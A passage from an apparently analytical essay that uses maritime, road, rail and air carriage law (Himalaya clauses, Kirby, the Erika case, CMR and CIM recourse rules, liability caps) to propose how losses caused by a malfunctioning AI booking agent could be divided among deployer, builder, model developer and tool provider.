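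This reasoning is an artificial account of what happens on a quay. Kovats, in *Who Is to Pay for the Stevedore's Negligence?*, objected that it removed much of the protection that the Hague Rules gave cargo owners. The objection is strong when a clause exempts the stevedore altogether, but weaker here, because the stevedore gained only the time limit that the carrier already had. A 1999 statute has since made the reasoning largely unnecessary in England by letting firms outside a contract rely directly on clauses meant to protect them.

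Treaty drafters gave subcontractors less protection than Himalaya clauses did. Article IV *bis* of the Hague-Visby Rules, added in 1968, extends the carrier's defences and cap to its servants and agents, and the cap limits the total recoverable from all of them and the carrier combined. The article excludes independent contractors, so Scruttons would still have needed a Himalaya clause. The CMR goes further and protects anyone whose services the road carrier uses.

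### Bound by a contract the owner never saw

The cap can also come from a contract that the cargo owner did not make. In the US Supreme Court case *Norfolk Southern Railway Co. v. James N. Kirby, Pty Ltd* (2004), an Australian manufacturer, Kirby, sold ten containers of machinery to a General Motors plant in Alabama. Kirby hired a freight forwarder, International Cargo Control (ICC), to arrange the whole journey. ICC hired the shipping line Hamburg Süd, which in turn hired the railway. The train derailed, causing an alleged $1.5 million in damage.

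Each contract had its own cap and its own Himalaya clause. The contract between ICC and Hamburg Süd, to which Kirby was not a party, limited liability to $500 a container, or $5,000 for the whole shipment. Kirby's contract with ICC set a cap for the land journey that was low but higher than Hamburg Süd's.

The court unanimously let the railway use both caps. The clause in Kirby's own contract was easy to apply, because it covered "any" contractor and the destination was 366 miles inland, so everyone must have expected a land carrier to take part. The court described its decision on the lower cap as a close call. It held that a cargo owner who entrusts goods to a middleman is bound by the caps that the middleman negotiates further down the chain, even if the owner did not authorise them. A carrier may not know whether its customer owns the goods or how many middlemen came before, and finding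 out could be costly or impossible.

Kirby could still sue ICC for the difference between the two caps. The court thought it logical for ICC to pay this difference because ICC was the only party that definitely knew about both contracts. This reasoning is sound as long as the middleman can pay. Kirby had also insured the machinery for its full value, so in practice the court was dividing the loss between businesses and their insurers.

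An AI deployer could put a Himalaya clause in its customer terms, extending its cap to the agent builder, the model developer and the tool provider. The clinics would at least have had a chance to read the clause. The second part of the decision would be more troubling if courts applied it to software. If the builder had accepted terms limiting the developer's liability to €10,000, a clinic that sued the developer might be held to that limit without having seen the terms, and would have to recover the rest from the companies that accepted them.

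The Supreme Court made its rule for shipping contracts, so courts would not have to follow it in AI cases. The practical argument for the rule still applies, because a model developer rarely knows who its customers' customers are. But that argument does not justify binding the patients, who, unlike Kirby, did not choose a middleman to negotiate for them.

### Exclusivity and passengers without a remedy

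A cap achieves little if the claimant can recover the rest of the loss through an ordinary negligence claim. The air conventions prevent this by making their remedies exclusive. Under Article 29 of the Montreal Convention, a claimant can bring an action for damages only under the treaty's conditions and limits, whatever the legal basis of the claim. Article 29 also rules out punitive damages.

The difficult cases involve harm on a journey for which the treaty gives no compensation. In *Sidhu v British Airways* (1996), passengers were flying to Malaysia in August 1990 when their aircraft stopped in Kuwait, a few hours after Iraq had invaded. Iraqi forces took them prisoner. The passengers argued that the airline had been negligent to land there. The House of Lords dealt with the case on the basis that they had no claim under the Warsaw Convention, which requires an accident and bodily injury.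 It held that they could not sue in negligence either, because the treaty provided the only remedies against the airline for injuries on an international flight.

The US Supreme Court reached the same result in *El Al Israel Airlines v Tseng* (1999). Security staff at a New York airport had intrusively searched Tsui Yuan Tseng before a flight to Tel Aviv. She suffered psychological harm but no bodily injury, so she could not recover damages under the treaty. The court held by eight votes to one that the treaty also barred her claim under New York law. Justice Stevens dissented because he thought a treaty should displace local law only if it does so clearly.

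The majority was reasonably concerned that, after an emergency landing, a passenger with a broken leg would face the treaty's cap while a traumatised but physically unhurt neighbour could sue under local law for an unlimited sum. But the court could have avoided this disparity without leaving Tseng without a remedy, for instance by allowing the local claim and applying the cap to it.

Later courts have differed in how firmly they apply exclusivity. Grigorieff (2021), in *The regime for international air carrier liability*, classifies their application as strict, liberal or defective, and discusses a possible overlap with the European Union's rules on compensation for delayed and cancelled flights.

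The danger in a liability statute for AI agents is that it could bar claims for kinds of harm it does not compensate. It might compensate only physical injury and property damage, for example, while excluding all other claims "arising from the operation of an AI agent". A patient who lost a day's wages would then get nothing under the statute and would also lose any claim they might have had under existing law. A safer statute would bar other claims only for the kinds of loss it compensates.

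### The *Erika* and the limits of immunity

The oil tanker *Erika* left Dunkirk for Italy in December 1999 carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It broke up in a storm and sank about 30 nautical miles off Brittany, polluting several hundred kilometres of coast. The judgment of the Cour de cassation (2012), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, describes a chain of firms at least as long as the one behind a typical AI agent. A Maltese company owned the 24-year-old ship. Panship maintained it and hired the crew. Selmont, a company in the Bahamas, ran its commercial business. RINA, an Italian classification society, had inspected and certified it. The oil company Total owned the cargo and had chartered the ship.

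The treaty directed the victims to the Maltese owner, whose liability was capped at about €12.8 million. *Sinistres dont les FIPOL ont à connaître* (2013), a paper by CRPM, an association of coastal regions, put the damage at roughly €850 million, more than sixty times the cap. An international fund paid only part of the difference, so the victims had reason to look for other defendants.

The injured parties sued through a criminal prosecution for pollution, which French law allowed them to join as civil claimants. The trial court convicted Total, RINA, the head of Panship and the man behind the owning company, and held that none of them could rely on the treaty's immunity. In 2010 the Paris appeal court upheld the convictions but treated the four differently on damages. It found that RINA and the head of Panship were not on the treaty's list of protected parties. The man behind the owning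 company was on the list but had lost his protection by knowingly cutting back on repairs.

The appeal court regarded Total as a charterer, and the treaty protects charterers "howsoever described". Total's own vetting rules required a yearly inspection for a tanker of this size and age, but it had chartered the *Erika* without a current one. The court considered this negligent, but did not think Total had known that pollution would probably follow. Total was therefore guilty of a crime, but the treaty still protected it from having to pay damages to the victims.

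The Cour de cassation removed Total's immunity in September 2012. It relied on the appeal court's finding that a proper inspection would have shown that the ship was unfit for Atlantic storms and that its class certificate had been renewed for only two months. It concluded that Total had been reckless and that its representative must have known pollution would probably result, and made Total jointly liable with the other three. According to CRPM, the French courts awarded €203.8 million in damages, about sixteen times the owner's cap.

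The reasoning is open to criticism because the treaty requires knowledge that damage will probably result, whereas the findings show what Total would have learned from an inspection it did not carry out. The Institut Français de la Mer, a French maritime association, publicly regretted the ruling. CRPM defended the ruling as a straightforward use of the treaty's exception, but also wrote that the immunity could not apply because these firms had control over the ship. Control cannot be a sufficient reason, since the treaty expressly protects managers and operators, whose job is to control ships.

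The decision could also discourage companies from setting up their own safety checks. Total lost its immunity because it had failed to follow its own inspection procedure. A charterer with no such procedure might have been harder to hold liable. Similarly, an AI developer that published a testing policy and skipped a step could be worse off than one that had promised nothing. A law could avoid this by requiring every developer to run the same basic tests.

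Anyone drafting a list of immune parties for AI risks leaving out firms in a position like RINA's. The nearest equivalents are the outside firms that audit or test models, which a drafter thinking mainly about developers and deployers could easily forget. The drafter could also forget cloud providers and suppliers of training data.

### Developer, builder or deployer?

Proposals for AI differ on which party should be liable. In 2020 the European Parliament favoured making operators liable, while the researcher Cristian Trout has argued for channelling liability for catastrophic harm to the developers of the most advanced models. The choice depends on whether the victim can identify the liable party, and whether that party can prevent the harm, pay for it, and recover the money from the others.

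| Test | Model developer | Agent builder | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the victim identify it? | Sometimes, if the service names its model | Rarely | Usually |
| Can it pay? | Usually, if it is a large company | Varies widely | Varies widely |
| What can it prevent? | Faults in the model | Poor instructions and missing safeguards | Excessive permissions and weak supervision |
| Can it recover from the others? | Yes on paper, but from many small firms | Only within its contracts on both sides | Only within its supplier's terms |

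The deployer is the easiest party to find. Its name is on the clinics' contract, and a patient can ask the clinic who runs the booking service. Few patients would know which company built the agent, and even fewer would know which model it used. The deployer is harder to find when it is a private individual, as in the Australian gym case, where the person who lost a reservation might have had no way of knowing that an agent was involved.

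Large developers are the most likely to be able to pay. A small booking company may have few assets, like a company whose only property is an old tanker. But not every developer is large or within reach of the local courts. Some release models for anyone to download and have no contract with users, so they may earn nothing from the use that causes the harm.

No single firm can prevent every failure. The deployer could have limited how many appointments its agent could cancel in an hour, which would have reduced the loss whatever its cause. Only the developer could correct a tendency in the model to misread messages, and doing so would help every business that used it. The builder has some influence over both kinds of failure because it chooses the model and writes the instructions, but it cannot retrain the model or make a customer supervise the agent.

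The deployer does worst when it seeks recourse from the builder. If it pays the clinics €400,000 and the builder's terms limit liability to €60,000, it bears at least €340,000 even if it can prove that the builder was entirely to blame. The Supreme Court left ICC with the same kind of gap, and a small deployer has less power than a freight forwarder to negotiate it away. A large developer can write terms that require its customers to reimburse it, but it would struggle to collect from thousands of small firms. It could instead spread the cost by charging all of them slightly more.

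No candidate does well on all four tests. The Montreal arrangement is probably the best fit for customers such as the clinics. The deployer would be liable for the whole service and the other firms for their own parts, so the clinics would have one obvious defendant and could still sue a supplier if they had evidence against it. This arrangement is less helpful to a patient with a serious injury, who needs a defendant able to pay and should not have to work out which component failed.

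### Whether the other firms should be immune

The main argument for immunity is that it saves money. If the clinics can sue all four firms for the full loss, each firm has to insure against that loss and hire lawyers if a claim arrives. This is particularly hard on the tool provider, which earns the least from the service. Directing claims to one firm also spares the clinics a trial in which four defendants blame one another.

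Channelling saves only part of the insurance expense, because an immune firm can still face a recourse claim from the firm that paid the injured party, and may need to insure against it. But recourse normally cannot exceed what that firm paid, so when the law caps one party's liability and makes the others immune, the cap in effect limits the whole chain's exposure. If Total's immunity had held in the *Erika* case, a recourse claim by the shipowner could have cost Total no more than about €12.8 million.

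This is a serious problem when copies of an agent share a fault. Suppose the model caused the €400 million loss in the earlier example of 1,000 businesses, and the developer is immune from claims by the victims. If its contracts limit recourse to €20,000 per business, the developer pays at most €20 million, although it was the only firm that could have corrected the fault. Copying the rules from either convention would not change this, because both let firms limit recourse by contract. Immunity is therefore easier to defend for the tool provider than for the developer, unless the law also stops the developer from limiting what deployers can recover from it.

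## Dividing the loss when the party at fault is unknown

Suppose the deployer has paid the clinics their €400,000 and wants its suppliers to contribute. If it could prove that one of them caused the cancellations, it would have a simple recourse claim, subject to any limits in its contracts. But nobody can tell which component failed, and if a court insisted on proof, the deployer would bear the whole loss just because it was the firm the clinics sued. Carriage law has fallback rules for this situation.

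### How road carriers share a loss

The CMR, the road convention, covers the problem in Articles 34 to 40, which apply when several carriers perform a journey under a single contract. A carrier joins that contract by accepting the goods and the consignment note, the document that travels with them, and becomes liable to the cargo owner for the whole journey. It also gives the previous carrier a dated, signed receipt, on which it notes any visible damage. If the second carrier signed for sound goods and the third for broken ones, the receipts are evidence that the damage happened while the second carrier had the goods.

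The owner can sue the first carrier, the last carrier, the one that had the goods when the damage happened, or several of these at once. A carrier that has paid the owner then recovers the money from the others as follows:

1. If one carrier was responsible, it bears the whole loss.
2. If several carriers caused the loss, each pays according to its degree of responsibility.
3. If nobody can establish who was responsible, or how to divide the responsibility, all the carriers pay in proportion to their shares of the carriage charge.
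4. If one carrier is insolvent, the others cover its unpaid share, again in proportion to the carriage charge.

In the clinic example, the price of the booking service replaces the carriage charge. Under step 3, the deployer bears €200,000, the agent builder €100,000, the model developer €80,000 and the tool provider €20,000. When all four firms can pay, each firm's share equals what it earns from €400,000 of customer payments. If the tool provider is insolvent, the deployer pays another €10,526, the agent builder €5,263 and the model developer €4,211 to cover its share.

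Under Article 39, if a court set the owner's compensation, a carrier that had notice of the case and a chance to take part cannot later dispute the payment. The article does not protect out-of-court settlements, so a deployer that settled quickly with the clinics might later have to prove that it had owed the money. Article 40 lets carriers replace the sharing rules with their own agreement.

### The rail exception for carriers that prove their innocence

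The rail convention, CIM, is Appendix B to the general treaty on international rail transport. Its Article 50 also divides an unexplained loss by shares of the carriage charge, but it excuses any carrier that proves it did not cause the damage. The rail rules for passengers and luggage contain the same exception. The CMR does not, so a haulier that can prove it was not at fault but cannot show who was still has to contribute.

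| Firm | Road rule | Road rule, tool provider insolvent | Rail rule, developer proves innocence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | €200,000 | €210,526 | €250,000 |
| Agent builder | €100,000 | €105,263 | €125,000 |
| Model developer | €80,000 | €84,211 | €0 |
| Tool provider | €20,000 | €0 | €25,000 |

The rail rule gives every firm a financial reason to keep records. The tool provider could probably prove most easily that it did not cause the loss, because its logged answers are easy to check. The developer would have more trouble proving that its model did not misread a message.

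Careful firms that cannot document their care bear the cost. If the developer proves its innocence, the builder's share rises from €100,000 to €125,000. If all three other firms do so, the builder pays the full €400,000, even though no one has shown that it did anything wrong. This result is defensible if one of the four must have been at fault and the other three have sound evidence, but much less so if the builder lacks records because the developer hosts the model and keeps the logs. A law based on the rail rule should therefore give each firm a right to copies of the logs that concern its own part of the service.

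With agents, every component may also have worked as its maker promised and the harm may have come from the combination, which hardly ever happens with a broken crate. All four firms might then prove their innocence. Article 50 has no rule for who contributes in that case, so the firm that paid the victim would presumably bear the loss.

The insolvency clause is odd too, because it spreads an insolvent carrier's share over all the others that took part in the journey, including, on a literal reading, any that have proved their innocence. If the developer were cleared and the tool provider were bankrupt, the developer would still owe €5,263 of the tool provider's €25,000 share.

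CIM has better procedural rules. A carrier seeking recourse must bring one action against everyone with whom it has not settled, or lose its claim against those it leaves out. The court must then decide all the claims in a single judgment. Without a similar rule for AI agents, the developer and the builder could each escape liability by blaming the other in a different court.

### A carrier that paid and could not recover

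A carrier can lose its right to recourse if compensation is paid through the wrong party. In *Rosewood Trucking Ltd. v Balaam* (Court of Appeal, 2005), P&O Ferrymasters agreed to carry television sets from Spain to England and subcontracted the job to Rosewood. Rosewood subcontracted it to another firm, which subcontracted it to Brian Balaam. Balaam's driver collected the sets and signed the consignment note. Thieves then took the lorry, trailer and cargo from a yard near Norwich.

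P&O compensated the sender, and Rosewood reimbursed P&O, as their contract required. Rosewood then claimed the money from Balaam under Article 37 of the CMR, which gives recourse to a carrier that has paid compensation "in compliance with the provisions of this Convention". The court rejected the claim. The sender could have sued P&O or Balaam but not Rosewood, which was neither the first carrier nor the last and had never held the goods. Rosewood had therefore paid because of its contract, not the convention. Rosewood could not make an ordinary contribution claim either, because an English statute rules out such claims between carriers where the CMR applies.

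Lord Justice Tuckey accepted that the result was unfortunate, since Balaam was solely responsible for the loss and would have had to pay if P&O had sued him. But the judge thought Rosewood could have protected itself, for instance with a clause in its own subcontract or by having P&O transfer its claim against Balaam in return for the payment.

An agent builder could easily end up in Rosewood's position. Suppose it promises to reimburse the deployer for any loss the agent causes and pays the €400,000, but a statute allows recourse only to firms that have compensated a victim directly. The judgment is a fair reading of the CMR's words, but the rule makes little sense as policy. A new law could avoid the problem by giving the right of recourse to whichever firm in the chain ended up paying.

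### When the unknown stage also decides the cap

The CMR's sharing rules work smoothly only when one treaty governs the whole journey. The container of pumps travels by road, sea and rail, so nobody can tell which treaty's cap applies without knowing where the housings cracked.

Transport lawyers have two main answers. Under network liability, each stage keeps the rules that would have governed a separate contract for that stage. This fits the existing treaties but doesn't settle which rules apply when a loss can't be traced to a stage. A uniform rule covers those losses by applying the same terms from door to door, but it can contradict mandatory treaties. One respondent to a United Nations consultation called a single regime attractive at first glance but unrealistic, because it would conflict with the CMR and CIM.

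UNCTAD/ICC (1992), a set of model contract terms from the UN's trade and development body and the International Chamber of Commerce, combines the two. The operator that sells the whole journey is liable unless it proves that neither it nor its subcontractors were at fault, with extra defences at sea for fire and the crew's navigation errors. The drafters considered full network liability far too complicated, but they kept part of it for the cap. If the loss is known to have happened on a stage with its own mandatory limit, that limit applies. Otherwise, the operator pays at most 2 Special Drawing Rights (SDR) per kilogram or 666.67 SDR per package, whichever is higher, if the journey includes a sea or inland waterway leg, and at most 8.33 SDR per kilogram if it does not.

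Suppose a six-tonne machine travels by sea, road and rail. If it breaks on the road, the CMR's limit of 8.33 SDR per kilogram gives a cap of 49,980 SDR. If it breaks on the railway, CIM's limit of 17 SDR per kilogram gives a cap of 102,000 SDR. If nobody can identify the stage, the cap is 12,000 SDR. An operator that knows the machine fell off a lorry therefore saves almost 38,000 SDR if the owner cannot find out. This discourages operators from keeping records, whereas the rail rule on recourse encourages it. Applying the highest cap unless the operator proves that the loss happened on a stage with a lower one would correct this.

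Even when the exact place of a loss is known, it may be unclear which stage of the journey the loss belongs to. In August 2011 the shipping line Hapag-Lloyd carried four containers of ferroniobium, an alloy used in steelmaking, from Montréal to Antwerp. A lorry was to take them on to a warehouse in the Netherlands. An unauthorised driver used the correct PINs to collect three of the containers from the Antwerp terminal. Nobody has established how the driver got the PINs.

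In *Iamgold Corporation v Hapag-Lloyd AG* (2019), a Canadian Federal Court case that depended on German law, Hapag-Lloyd admitted liability for the theft of about 66 tonnes of cargo. The owners had lost roughly $1.6 million. Hapag-Lloyd owed C$209,582 if the theft counted as part of the sea leg, or C$872,910 if it counted as part of the road leg. German law does not normally treat time at a terminal as a separate stage, so the judge had to assign the theft to one of the two legs.

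Hapag-Lloyd's expert argued that the road leg had not begun, because the thief's lorry was not the one the line had hired. The owners' expert replied that the terminal used PINs to hand containers over to road hauliers, so the risk of a false driver belonged to the road leg. Justice Southcott agreed with the owners' expert. He relied on German decisions that assign a loss to the leg whose characteristic risk caused it. In one, a crate fell off a terminal's trailer as workers moved it towards a waiting lorry, and the court assigned the damage to the road leg. In another, thieves drove concrete mixers out of a terminal where they were waiting for a ship, and the court assigned the loss to the sea leg.

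Southcott regarded a break-in differently, as a storage risk rather than a road risk. If the thieves had broken in to take the containers, the theft would presumably have cost Hapag-Lloyd about C$663,000 less. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the decision in *Hapag-Lloyd AG v Iamgold Corporation* (2021), almost nine years after the owners had sued.

A law that set different caps for "model faults", "tool faults" and "deployment faults" would lead to the same argument. If a model misreads an appointment because the calendar interface returned the date in an unusual format, the error could plausibly be called a model fault or a tool fault. One cap for the whole service would spare the clinics this dispute, and the firms could still argue about the cause among themselves.

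### Shares agreed in advance

Shipowners and charterers, the firms that hire ships, can avoid much of that argument by dividing cargo claims in fixed shares. Both may contribute to cargo damage, since the owner's crew runs the ship while the charterer often arranges the loading. Their P&I clubs, the mutual insurers that cover such claims, have recommended such shares since 1970 for charters on certain standard forms. The current terms are in the International Group of P&I Clubs' *Inter-Club New York Produce Exchange Agreement 2011 (as amended July 2025)* (2025).

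| Source of the cargo claim | Owner pays | Charterer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Unseaworthiness, or errors in navigating or managing the ship | 100% | 0% |
| Loading, stowage, unloading or other handling | 0% | 100% |
| The same, if the charter makes the ship's master responsible for handling | 50% | 50% |
| Missing cargo, cargo carried past its port, delay and all other claims | 50% | 50% |

The equal split in the last row does not apply if there is "clear and irrefutable evidence" that one side's act or neglect caused the claim. That side then pays the whole claim, even if the act was not careless. Mondaq's *No fault regime confirmed when apportioning liability under the inter club agreement* reports a 2017 English appeal ruling that only the cause of the claim matters.

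Kaye (2025), in a notice with the same title, explains that the agreement is meant to avoid long and expensive litigation. He says it still works well, but he is a claims manager at one of the clubs and so not a neutral judge. The clubs amended the agreement in 2025 because some parties had argued that a claim decided by a court did not count as "settled". The system probably depends on the same insurers meeting repeatedly, sometimes on the owner's side and sometimes on the charterer's, so that an unfair share of one claim tends to even out over hundreds of others.

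Insurers of AI firms could draw up a similar table. The deployer might bear all of a loss caused by excessive permissions, and the tool provider all of a loss caused by wrong calendar data, with preset shares for everything else. However, gains and losses would even out less, because a developer is nearly always the supplier and a small deployer the buyer. A table that favoured developers would therefore favour them every time.

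### Whether the cap applies between firms in the chain

A failure can damage one of the firms involved as well as an outside victim. In July 2012, chemicals in containers aboard the *MSC Flaminia* exploded in mid-Atlantic and started a fire. Three crew members died, and the ship suffered extensive damage. The container line MSC had chartered the ship from its owner, Conti. Arbitrators awarded Conti about $200 million, and MSC tried to use the LLMC, the convention that caps the total payable for one incident, to limit what it owed.

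In *MSC Mediterranean Shipping Company SA v Conti 11 Container Schiffahrts-GmbH* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that a charterer can use the cap even against a claim by the shipowner for the shipowner's own losses. The convention defines "shipowner" to include charterers, managers and operators, and does not distinguish between claims from inside and outside that group. Conti, the owner, objected that an owner might end up claiming against a fund it had set up itself. The court did not find this absurd, because an owner with damaged property on board is in the same position as anyone else whose property was damaged.

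MSC gained much less from the ruling than this suggests. The convention limits only certain kinds of claim, and damage to the ship is not one of them. Conti's payments to national authorities and its costs of removing firefighting water and waste were part of the repair, so MSC had to pay them in full. It could limit its liability only for the cost of unloading and decontaminating the cargo.

For AI agents, a firm's own claim could use up money the victims need. Suppose a law capped the developer's total liability for the clinic incident at €300,000. If the clinics were the only claimants, they would receive all of it towards their €400,000 claim. If the deployer also claimed €200,000 for its own lost business, and the fund were divided in proportion to the claims, the clinics would receive only €200,000. The law could prevent this by ranking the claims of the clinics and their patients ahead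 of those of any firm in the chain.

### Is revenue a fair measure?

Revenue is a practical fallback because firms can usually work out their shares from invoices before anything goes wrong, so insurers can price them. It also protects the tool provider, which would owe €20,000, compared with €100,000 if the four firms split the loss equally. But like any sharing rule, it weakens each firm's incentive to take care, since a firm pays only part of the loss it causes.

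In haulage, a carrier's share of the charge roughly reflects how far it took the goods and how long it had them, and so its opportunity to damage them. Prices in an agent chain have no such connection with risk. The deployer's €50 includes the cost of salespeople and customer support. A developer that lets anyone download its model for free would owe nothing. If competition halved the developer's price to €10 and the deployer kept the difference, the developer's share of the same €400,000 loss would fall from €80,000 to €40,000 and the deployer's would rise to €240,000, although neither had changed its behaviour. A firm could also lower its share by charging less for the model and more for some other service.

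Dividing losses by revenue is therefore tolerable when they are rare and unexplained, but not when they recur. Carriage law treats each consignment separately, which is reasonable when each crate has its own history. When many services use copies of one model, a cause that can't be identified from one case may become obvious from many. If thirty services with different builders and tools all cancel appointments on the same weekend, and the model is the only thing they have in common, the developer should not be able to treat each loss as unexplained and pay 20% of it. A law could let deployers combine their evidence, and could shift the loss to the developer once such a pattern appears.

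### Tracing the cause instead

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating each party's responsibility rather than falling back on a fixed share. Agents would produce a continuous record linking each step to the components behind it and the parties responsible for them. The paper defines a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if that party's relevant decisions had been removed or neutralised and everything else had stayed the same. The contribution would count only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any responsibility left over would go to institutions, such as certifiers, regulators or compensation schemes, that could have closed the gap but did not.

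This idea is more realistic for software than for a dropped crate, because investigators can sometimes run the events again. Suppose they replay the clinics' weekend 100 times and the agent wrongly cancels the appointments in 90 runs. It does so in 40 runs if the builder gives clearer instructions, 50 if the developer corrects the model, 80 if the deployer tightens permissions, and still 90 if the tool provider changes the calendar interface. The contributions are 0.5 for the builder, 0.4 for the developer, 0.1 for the deployer and nothing for the tool provider. If all of them could have foreseen the harm and institutions bear no share, the builder owes €200,000, the developer €160,000 and the deployer €40,000. The deployer's share is a fifth of what it would owe under the revenue rule.

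The formula fails when two faults are each enough to cause the harm. If the model would have cancelled the appointments whatever the instructions said, and the instructions would have led any model to cancel them, correcting only one fault would not prevent the harm. Both firms then have a contribution of zero, and the whole loss falls on institutions that may have no money set aside for it. Courts have long had special rules for such cases, and a law using this formula would need one too. The results also depend on what the investigators substitute, since better replacement instructions increase the original builder's calculated contribution.

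Hu and colleagues also propose a "responsibility tensor", a three-way table that scores each party for each harm under headings such as law, ethics and professional practice. Weights chosen for the particular use combine the scores into one share per party. They acknowledge that people will disagree about the weights and argue that it is better to disagree openly. But a court cannot divide €400,000 until somebody has set the weights, and each firm will prefer weights that favour it.

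Their experiments support the more modest claim that monitors can predict failures from the early steps of a run. On four sets of test tasks, including web navigation and customer service, the monitors did this much better than chance. In web navigation, for example, they gave a 51% risk of failure to runs in which the agent had entered a badly matched search query. Such predictions could be very useful for stopping an agent in time, but they do not measure who caused the failure. The researchers attribute the bad query to the developer of the agent's search skill for not setting proper limits, but the model could equally have misunderstood the task. They do not calculate any party's percentage share of responsibility.

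Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would divide liability according to how far each party's deliberate choices, from the developer's training objective to the user's instructions, shaped the harmful output. He accepts that this is hard to prove when several companies build one system, and suggests borrowing from Superfund, the American law on cleaning up contaminated land. As he describes it, each party is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. This resembles the rail rule, but Hilbert offers no formula for setting the starting shares. American courts have often applied Superfund more harshly, making one polluter pay for an entire clean-up unless it can show a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. The tool provider could then owe €400,000 instead of €20,000. Hilbert accepts liability for the full amount when several parties' contributions cannot be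 separated.

Neither proposal removes the need for a fallback. Hu and colleagues say their method can identify the parties in the chain even without full records, but this does not determine each party's share of the loss. Replays could reduce the number of unexplained losses if the evidence survives. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model for as long as a recourse claim was possible. A neutral laboratory would need access to it, because a developer that ran the tests itself would be producing the evidence for its own defence.

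## How the caps are set and how they went out of date

The firms in a chain can divide only what the claimant can recover, and under the carriage conventions that amount often has little to do with the loss. The conventions cap it at a fixed rate multiplied by the number of units, such as packages, kilograms or tons of shipping. The choice of unit has mattered as much as the rate. Both have gone out of date, and a law on AI agents could easily go out of date in the same ways.

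### One machine under six treaties

Suppose a carrier destroys a 500 kg crate containing a machine worth 20,000 SDR. The SDR's value is based on a basket of major currencies, and TT Club valued it at $1.33 in July 2024, so the machine is worth about $26,600. How much the owner recovers depends on how the machine was being transported.

The Hague-Visby Rules (British text, *The Hague Rules as amended by the Brussels Protocol 1968*) cap the claim at 666.67 SDR per package or 2 SDR per kilogram, whichever is higher. The Hamburg Rules (United Nations edition, 1994) and the Rotterdam Rules use the same formula with higher rates. The road treaty, the *Convention on the Contract for the International Carriage of Goods by Road* (1956), bases its cap on weight alone, as do the conventions on rail and air. The air rate rose to 26 SDR per kilogram on 28 December 2024, according to *2024 Revised Limits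 of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024), a notice from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency.

| Convention | Rate in SDR | One crate of 500 kg | Twenty boxes of 25 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague-Visby (sea) | 666.67 per package or 2 per kg | 1,000 | 13,333 |
| Hamburg (sea) | 835 per package or 2.5 per kg | 1,250 | 16,700 |
| Rotterdam (sea, not in force) | 875 per package or 3 per kg | 1,500 | 17,500 |
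| CMR (road) | 8.33 per kg | 4,165 | 4,165 |
| CIM (rail) | 17 per kg | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Montreal (air) | 26 per kg | 13,000 | 13,000 |

The last column shows the caps if the owner had taken the machine apart and packed it in twenty equal boxes, and the carrier had lost them all. The weight and value are the same, but the Hague-Visby cap is more than thirteen times higher. The owner recovers far more from an airline than from a shipping line if the machine is in one crate, but slightly less if it is in twenty boxes.

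People who compare the conventions often overlook that the Hague-Visby cap is higher than the road cap for packages of up to 80 kg. Michael Sturley advised the American delegation in the Rotterdam negotiations. In *The Rotterdam Rules Convention*, a collection from CMI, the international association of maritime lawyers, he complains that some delegates assumed land and air law to be more generous simply because the rates per kilogram were higher. He gives the example of a container of bicycles that disappeared in Belgium. Each package weighed less than 25 kg, so the carrier asked for the road cap, which was well below even the $500 per package that American sea law allows.

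Hague-Visby counts the boxes in a container separately only if the transport document lists them. Otherwise, the whole container is one package. The original Hague Rules cap claims at £100 "per package or unit", with no alternative based on weight, and courts have had to decide what a unit is. In *Kyokuyo v Maersk Line* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2017), the cargo owner claimed about £858,000 for frozen tuna, and the judge counted each loose piece as a unit. If he had counted containers instead, the Hague cap would have been a few hundred pounds.

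### A fund that all the claimants share

A shipowner can also face thousands of claims from one accident, each within its own cap. The LLMC therefore limits the total according to the ship's tonnage, a measure of its size. Ghana's shipping statute has a typical formula, which UK P&I Club's *Package and Kilo Limitations of 148 Countries & Ratification of Conventions* sets out. It limits the total to 167,000 SDR for a ship of up to 500 tons, plus 167 SDR for each further ton up to 30,000 and a lower amount for each ton above that.

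For a ship of 10,000 tons, the fund for property claims is 167,000 + (9,500 × 167), or 1,753,500 SDR. If cargo owners have valid claims totaling 7,014,000 SDR, each receives a quarter of its claim. The package cap applies first, so the owner of the 500 kg crate has a claim for 1,000 SDR and receives 250 SDR for a machine worth 20,000. States that have adopted a later protocol to the LLMC use higher rates, which were last raised in 2015. Under those rates, the same ship's fund would be 6,342,000 SDR, and the crate's owner would receive about 904 SDR.

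American law caps a shipowner's liability at the value of the ship after the accident, plus the freight it was due to earn. Sturley points out that this leaves the least money for claims when the damage is greatest, because a sunken ship is worth almost nothing. *Pushing the limits* (Carey, 2024), a paper on liability for crewless ships, reports that the owners of the *Dali*, the container ship that brought down a bridge in Baltimore in March 2024, asked to limit their liability under this law. The same rule would favor AI developers, since a model that its developer has to withdraw after a disaster is probably worth little.

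### Paying for a higher cap

A shipper who finds the cap too low can declare the value of the goods before shipment and have the carrier enter it in the transport document. The declared value then replaces the cap, and the carrier normally charges more. The owner of the machine could declare 20,000 SDR and recover the full amount. The carrier can still prove that the goods were worth less, and under Hague-Visby it owes nothing if the shipper knowingly misstated their value.

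This option makes a low cap easier to defend, but shippers very rarely use it, as Sturley and the US Supreme Court in *Kirby* both note. Most buy cargo insurance instead, which is usually cheaper. Carriers are also reluctant to accept declared values. TT Club warns its members that they may lose some of their own insurance cover if they accept one without telling the club. So for insured goods, the cap mostly determines how the cargo's insurer and the carrier's insurer split the loss.

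An older justification for the rule, separate from insurance, is that a carrier that does not know a parcel contains diamonds cannot guard it properly or charge for the risk. Under a British statute of 1830, a carrier of items such as jewellery, silk or banknotes owed nothing for a package worth more than £10 unless the sender had declared its value and paid the higher rate. Like the sender, a clinic that asks an agent to tidy its diary usually knows much better than the deployer what a ruined diary would cost.

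### Reasons for having caps at all

Cargo caps began partly as protection for cargo owners. Before the Hague Rules, carriers wrote limits into their contracts, and one American court enforced a clause that valued each package at $5. During the Hague negotiations, the French delegate Léopold Dor warned that a treaty would achieve nothing if shipowners could still limit their liability to "a trifling amount". The treaty therefore lets a carrier agree to a higher cap but not a lower one. A statutory cap for AI agents might likewise raise what some customers recover, because suppliers' contracts often already set low limits.

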